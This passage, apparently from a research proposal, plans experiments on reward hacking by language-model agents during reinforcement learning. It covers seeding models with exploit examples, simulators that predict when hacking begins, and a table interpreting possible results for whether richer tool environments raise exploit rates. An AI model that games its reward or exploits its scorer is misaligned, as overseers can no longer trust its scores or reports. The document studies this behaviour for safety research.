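One remedy is to show the model some examples of cheating before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained exploits. Two of these models then cheated in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at their peak during reinforcement learning, but another, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly cheated. A richer environment might be safer because its exploits are harder to find, and showing the model an exploit in advance removes that advantage. This is a serious drawback for testing the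 complexity claim, because the experiment can then measure how quickly an exploit spreads but not how likely the agent is to discover it.

Small models can help researchers choose the pressure levels. If every level falls before the exploit takes over, or every level falls after, the environments may look the same. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking under eight new recipes. The predicted medians were off by 11 percent on average, a smaller error than they got from five real runs of each recipe. But all the recipes drew on the same pool of problems, so the simulator can't replace training in each new environment.

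Eighty-eight of the cheapest runs would be enough to estimate how much runs vary and to check the analysis code. Prime Intellect reports that one of its runs cost $0.64 and took about 30 minutes, so 88 would cost less than $60. But the model in those runs only writes text, so they could not test the effect of tools.

### What each result would mean

The experimenter should write down how each result will be interpreted before training begins. The interpretations in the table are valid only if the audits are equally accurate in all environments, or if the experimenter has corrected for the difference. One family of tasks can't establish the complexity claim in general, but a clear negative result would refute the claim that richer environments are always worse.

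| Result in the richer environment | What it would say about the complexity claim |
|---|---|
| True reward peaks earlier on both measures of pressure, even with equally accurate proxies | Strong support |
| True reward peaks earlier, but not once the proxies are equally accurate | Support for a practical version: richer environments are worse because scorers cover them less well |
| The peak comes at the same pressure, but true reward falls faster afterwards | Support for greater damage, but only under heavy optimisation |
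| Exploits are more common by the same amount at every pressure level, including zero | Support for the claim as worded, but no sign that optimisation makes the environment matter more |
| Exploits jump suddenly, and the jump disappears when the experimenter blocks one route | Support for the idea that richness adds exploits, and evidence that a repair can remove the added risk |
| Write is worse than Read-only, but Read-only is no worse than Basic | Support for a narrower claim about powerful actions, and evidence against one about the number of tools |
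| Exploits are rarer but more severe | Evidence against the part of the claim about frequency, and support for the part about harm |
| Scores are lower, but exploits are no more common or severe | No support: the honest task is harder |
| Exploits are rarer at equal compute but not at equal pressure | No evidence against the claim: the agent has learned less |
| Exploit rates are equal, and the data rule out a difference of 5 points | Evidence against any large effect in these environments |
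| True reward peaks later and exploits are rarer at equal pressure, although proxy reward has risen as much | Direct evidence against the claim |
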